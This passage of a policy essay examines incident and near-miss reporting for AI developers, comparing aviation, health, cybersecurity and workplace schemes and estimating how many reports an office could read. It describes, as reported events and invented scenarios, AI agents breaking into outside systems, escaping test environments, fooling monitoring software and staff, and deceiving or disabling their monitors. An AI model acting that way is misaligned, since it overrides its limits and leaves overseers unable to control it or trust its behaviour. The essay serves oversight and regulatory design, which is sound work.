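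Direct notices are also a check on the agency. Hugging Face announced its intrusion before anyone knew whose model was responsible, and the law should leave victims equally free to publish what a developer tells them. If the developer played down the incident in its report to the agency, a victim with its own records could then contradict it.

It is harder to decide how far to protect the confidential report. Barring its use in private lawsuits, as CIRCIA does, would not hurt plaintiffs much, because they could still obtain logs and question witnesses, and it would let engineers write down what they think went wrong. Barring its use in enforcement would do more harm, because a developer could admit in the report that it had ignored repeated warnings and face no penalty if the regulator had no other evidence.

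Congress could accept that drawback in CIRCIA because the reporting company is usually the victim of a crime. An AI developer whose agent broke into someone else's system is closer to being responsible for the break-in. A legislature could therefore adopt CIRCIA's protection against private lawsuits but let regulators act on the report, with a smaller penalty for a developer that reported promptly and fully. Some developers would still write cautiously because they could be fined, so the agency would need the power to ask follow-up questions and demand the records behind the answers.

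## Near misses

Breach laws generally do not require companies to report failed attacks. If an intruder tries a thousand stolen passwords on the clothing shop's server and none of them works, the shop does not have to tell anyone. It also does not have to report a flaw in the server that an engineer fixed before any intruder found it. Breach law therefore offers little guidance on near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

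The HIPAA security rule in US health law is an exception. It requires a hospital's contractor to tell the hospital about every security incident it learns of, including attempted intrusions. Because automated programs constantly probe internet servers, contracts commonly include a sentence giving advance notice that failed attempts are always happening and that the contractor will not report them individually. The contractor thereby complies with the rule without telling the hospital anything new.

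The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive makes near-miss reports voluntary. Authorities may deal with compulsory reports first, and a voluntary report cannot create new obligations for the organisation that sent it.

### Why near misses matter more for AI

Breach regulators can do without reports of near misses because they have many actual breaches to study. But the catastrophes that the state AI laws are meant to prevent have not happened, so nobody can compare their causes.

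The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of a disaster were 26% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of ten years without one. Ten years without a disaster would therefore rule out only annual risks above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Near misses are much more common than disasters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

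The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used such events since 1979 to estimate how close reactors have come to serious accidents. The same method could work for AI. In an invented example, agents across the industry escape their test environments 20 times a year. Automated monitoring misses one escape in ten, and staff fail to stop one in 50 of those before it causes a disaster. The expected number of disasters is

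20 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 0.04 a year

or one every 25 years. Nobody could get this figure by counting disasters, but an agency that received near-miss reports could count the escapes and the missed alerts. The one in 50 is harder to estimate, because only two escapes a year get that far, so it would have to come partly from exercises.

The calculation is also valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A model that can fool the monitoring software may be able to fool the staff as well. If staff failed to stop half the escapes that the software missed, there would be one disaster a year instead of one every 25 years. Near-miss reports would help test this too, if they recorded which safeguards failed together.

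A near miss can also warn of a particular event. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's own account lists several warning signs in the weeks before that intrusion.

Counting the wrong near misses can mislead, however. On 20 April 2010, executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The rig exploded that evening and killed 11 people. Slips and falls have different causes from blowouts, so a good record on one was little evidence of safety from the other. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it collected thousands of reports of rude chatbots and treated a drop in those reports as evidence that agents were staying under control.

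### Reporting systems in nine industries

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system using seven dimensions. The table shows these dimensions for California's SB 53 and the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme for US aviation workers.

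| Dimension | Aviation Safety Reporting System | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning and accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individual aviation workers, to NASA | Frontier developers and members of the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near misses | Actual harm, except in the deception category |
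| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential, then removed | Known to the state but not the public |
| What happens afterwards | Safety alerts and a public database | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |

Wei and Heim count a near miss as a kind of incident, but the OECD classifies it as a hazard. If a law required reports of "AI incidents" without defining the term, it would be unclear whether near misses were included.

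In the industries studied, mandatory reporting mostly applies to serious harm. For example, hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions. These requirements can produce most of a regulator's information. By one estimate, device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database because the law requires them to.

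Mandatory reporting needs a clear threshold. Wei and Heim give the example of the US road safety regulator, which was vague about which documents on possible defects carmakers had to hand over. Carmakers gave confusing answers and denied that there were defects or that the defects affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. The threshold must also be high enough that the agency receiving the reports can handle them.

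Near-miss systems are usually voluntary. Wei and Heim think they could be mandatory, but find a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, since it did no harm. They recommend voluntary channels alongside any mandatory duty, because severe events are rare and many different people know about the lesser ones. They warn that a near-miss system needs clear definitions and enough detail in each report for others to learn from it.

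### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA had the space agency, NASA, run it. NASA has no power over airlines or pilots. A report goes through the following steps:

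1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, cabin crew member or other aviation worker describes the event on a form and sends it to NASA.
2. NASA's analysts read the report. If it concerns a crime or an accident, they pass it to the authorities with the reporter's name.
3. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a misleading runway sign, NASA alerts the people who can fix it without saying who reported it.
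4. An analyst may phone the reporter to ask for missing details.
5. NASA date-stamps the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and sends it back as proof of filing. It also removes other details that could identify the people involved.
6. The anonymised account can then go into a database that anyone may search.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. FAA rules bar the agency from using the report in enforcement, except for crimes and accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the penalty for a person who filed a report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

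Suppose a pilot climbs 400 feet above her assigned altitude because she misheard the controller, and files a report the next day. The FAA can still use radar data to establish the violation and put it on her record, but it will not suspend her licence. This protection would not apply if she had flown too high on purpose.

The scheme had received more than 2 million reports by 2023, an average of over 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim say it succeeded because it removed identities, it limited enforcement, and the FAA involved the industry in the design from the start. They note that it has uncovered safety information no other source provided.

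A similar scheme for American railways did much worse even though NASA runs it too, so trust in NASA was not enough by itself. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

### Why the aviation model may not fit AI developers

The aviation scheme protects individuals. A pilot can lose her livelihood if her licence is suspended, so a promise not to suspend it gives her a good reason to report. A frontier developer has much less to gain from a waived fine, because the maximum fines under the state AI laws are so low. It is more likely to worry about lawsuits, a delayed product or a competitor learning how it trains its models, and the aviation scheme doesn't protect against any of these.

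The condition about the previous five years would also work badly for companies. A careful pilot can easily go five years without a violation, but a company whose agents carry out millions of tasks probably could not. After one adverse finding, the company would have no reason to report anything until the five years were up.

AI reports are also harder to anonymise. A report about a misheard altitude could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but there are so few frontier developers that a report may identify the company even with names removed. A pilot can also describe from memory what she did, while the explanation for an agent's behaviour may be in logs that belong to the company.

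Wei and Heim have further doubts. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. An AI agency as close to developers as the FAA is to airlines might also look like a case of regulatory capture.

The model fits AI better if the reporters are individual engineers and outside testers. Several thousand people work on frontier models, and some of them see near misses that their employers would rather not discuss. These reporters would need protection from their employers more than from a regulator. A law would have to override confidentiality agreements and forbid retaliation. Even then, people on a small team might guess which colleague had reported.

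For reports from companies, British workplace law may be a better model. Employers must report specified "dangerous occurrences", such as the collapse of lifting equipment or contact between machinery and an overhead power line, even if nobody is hurt. Because the rules list these events, a building firm doesn't have to judge how close a falling crane came to killing someone.

### Near misses in the AI laws

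*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that no binding AI framework required near-miss reports as of April 2026. The Illinois law, which followed in July, uses the same four incident categories as California's, so it adds no general duty to report near misses.

The deception category is the closest thing to a near-miss duty in the three state laws, because it doesn't require harm. It applies only when there is deception, so it would not cover an agent that broke out openly before staff stopped it.

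The EU's AI Act doesn't cover near misses either, because its definition of a serious incident leaves out potential harm. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to consider near misses when they identify a model's risks. But the code sets no deadline for reporting near misses other than serious cybersecurity breaches, such as stolen weights, so a developer can follow it without disclosing most of them.

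Practice is only slightly ahead of the law. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although such systems are standard in older high-risk industries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Since that measure combines the two, the share with a working near-miss system may be lower.

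### Mandatory, voluntary or penalty-free

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose three channels: mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from those outside the mandate, and reports from the public. They argue that each channel is inadequate alone. In American healthcare, for example, reliance on voluntary reporting left incidents unreported and produced data that nobody could compare. The 2024 paper defines an incident as an event that caused harm. Their 2025 follow-up, also from CSET, sets out what a mandatory report should contain. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the follow-up also counts near misses as incidents and supports mandatory reporting of every incident, however minor.

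The case for such a broad duty is that an agency can't know in advance which small events belong to a dangerous pattern. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the duty also creates more work for companies and the agency, especially if people have to read every report.

In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) prefer a voluntary national hub for the United States, modelled partly on the aviation scheme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards but does not enforce rules, would probably run it. The hub would accept reports of hazards as well as harm, keep sensitive details confidential and require as little information as possible. Companies that contributed could get earlier or fuller access to other companies' reports, which would give them a reason to take part other than avoiding penalties.

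India also wants to separate reporting from punishment. In January 2025, a government subcommittee proposed a national database of AI incidents and advised that it should not start as an enforcement tool or aim to penalise people who report. The government's AI governance guidelines kept the database proposal that November. Because the guidelines are not law, they could not stop a court or another regulator from using a report. Congress gave companies firmer protection in CIRCIA by writing limits on the use of reports into the statute. India's existing duty to report cyberattacks within six hours remains, so a company might have to send one report under threat of penalty and another without it.

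The disagreement is largely about whether companies would report if they didn't have to. The railway scheme suggests that many would not. In 2026, AI developers also took weeks or months to tell some organisations about intrusions by the developers' agents, even though these were actual incidents rather than near misses. On the other side, Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of lawsuits. Physicians are not companies and may not act as they say they would, but their answers suggest that legal risk discourages reporting.

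A mandate to report near misses would also be hard to enforce. The victim may discover it when an agent breaks into another company, but when a safeguard stops the agent in time, only the developer knows, and it could stay silent with little risk of being caught. A large fine would not change this much unless outsiders could inspect the developer's logs.

A legislature could make a few kinds of near miss mandatory and leave the rest voluntary. Gomez and colleagues suggest three conditions that together justify acting before harm occurs:

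- There is little time to intervene.
- Severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does.
- No single organisation can see both the cause of the danger and the resulting harm.

The theft of a dangerous model's weights meets all three. So does a model giving a user workable instructions for a nerve agent, because the developer can see the conversation but not what the user does next. An AI agent that tries and fails to open a blocked website during testing meets none of them, so a voluntary report or a monthly count would be enough.

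Actual harm can be a poor measure of how serious a near miss was. Gomez and colleagues describe how researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. The database contained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, which work like passwords for software. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 or 3 out of 5, but the potential harm at 4 or 5 if a criminal had found the database first.

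### How many reports an office could read

The number of reports depends mostly on how the law defines a near miss. In an example with invented numbers, a state office oversees six developers and has four analysts, each with 1,600 hours a year for reports.

Under a narrow definition, a developer must report only if an outsider copies its weights, an agent gets into an outside system without permission, or a model disables or deceives its monitors outside a test. Each developer has eight such events a year, and an analyst spends 20 hours on each one, including follow-up questions. Under a wide definition, a developer must report every time an agent acts against its instructions or restrictions, even if a safeguard blocks the action. Each developer has 400 such events a week, and an analyst needs half an hour to read each report.

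| Arrangement (invented figures) | What analysts examine each year | Hours | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | 48 reports | 960 | 0.6 |
| Wide definition, every report read | 124,800 reports | 62,400 | 39 |
| Narrow reports, plus a 2% random sample of the wide ones | 48 + 2,496 reports | 2,208 | 1.4 |
| Narrow reports, plus the 1% of wide reports that software flags, at two hours each | 48 + 1,248 reports | 3,456 | 2.2 |
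| Narrow reports, plus quarterly summaries | 48 reports, 24 summaries and 1,200 records | 2,520 | 1.6 |

The last row allows 40 hours for each summary, plus half an hour for each underlying record the office requests, assuming it requests 50 records per summary.

Four analysts could easily handle the narrow definition but could read only about a tenth of the reports under the wide one. A national agency might manage more. At an assumed $200,000 per analyst, including overheads, 39 analysts would cost $7.8 million a year. Croxton and colleagues estimate that their hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, but they based that range on other programmes' budgets, not on an expected number of reports.

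The wide figure could also be too low. Schwab and colleagues write that in ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. At that rate, a developer would need only about 210 runs a week to produce 400 events, not counting anything a safeguard blocked. Those ten runs may not be typical, but a large developer tests its models constantly.

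Random sampling works well for estimating how common something is, but it is likely to miss rare events. If 5% of the wide reports involve an agent interfering with its monitoring, a 2% sample would normally put the share between about 4% and 6%. If ten of the 124,800 reports contain signs of a serious danger, the sample has only an 18% chance of including any of them. The office should therefore read every report on the narrow list and sample only the rest.

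Software can read all the reports, and by late 2026 AI models can do this cheaply. But software may miss a kind of event it wasn't set up to look for, as Anthropic's search for intrusions missed the false murder tip. An office would also have reason to be wary of using a developer's model to judge reports about that model. Checking a random sample of the reports the software passed over would show how often passing them over was a mistake.

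Periodic summaries leave most of the work to the developer, which counts its near misses in categories that the office sets. Without common categories, a developer could make its figures look better by counting 50 attempts by one agent as a single event. The office compares the counts over time and between developers. The rates could also be used for tolerance monitoring, in which an abnormal rise triggers a full report. But the office would learn of a new danger up to three months late, so summaries can't replace prompt reports of the events on the narrow list.

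California already has a suitable channel for reporting near misses. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The legislature could require those summaries to include near-miss counts, and could let the office ask for the records behind the counts.
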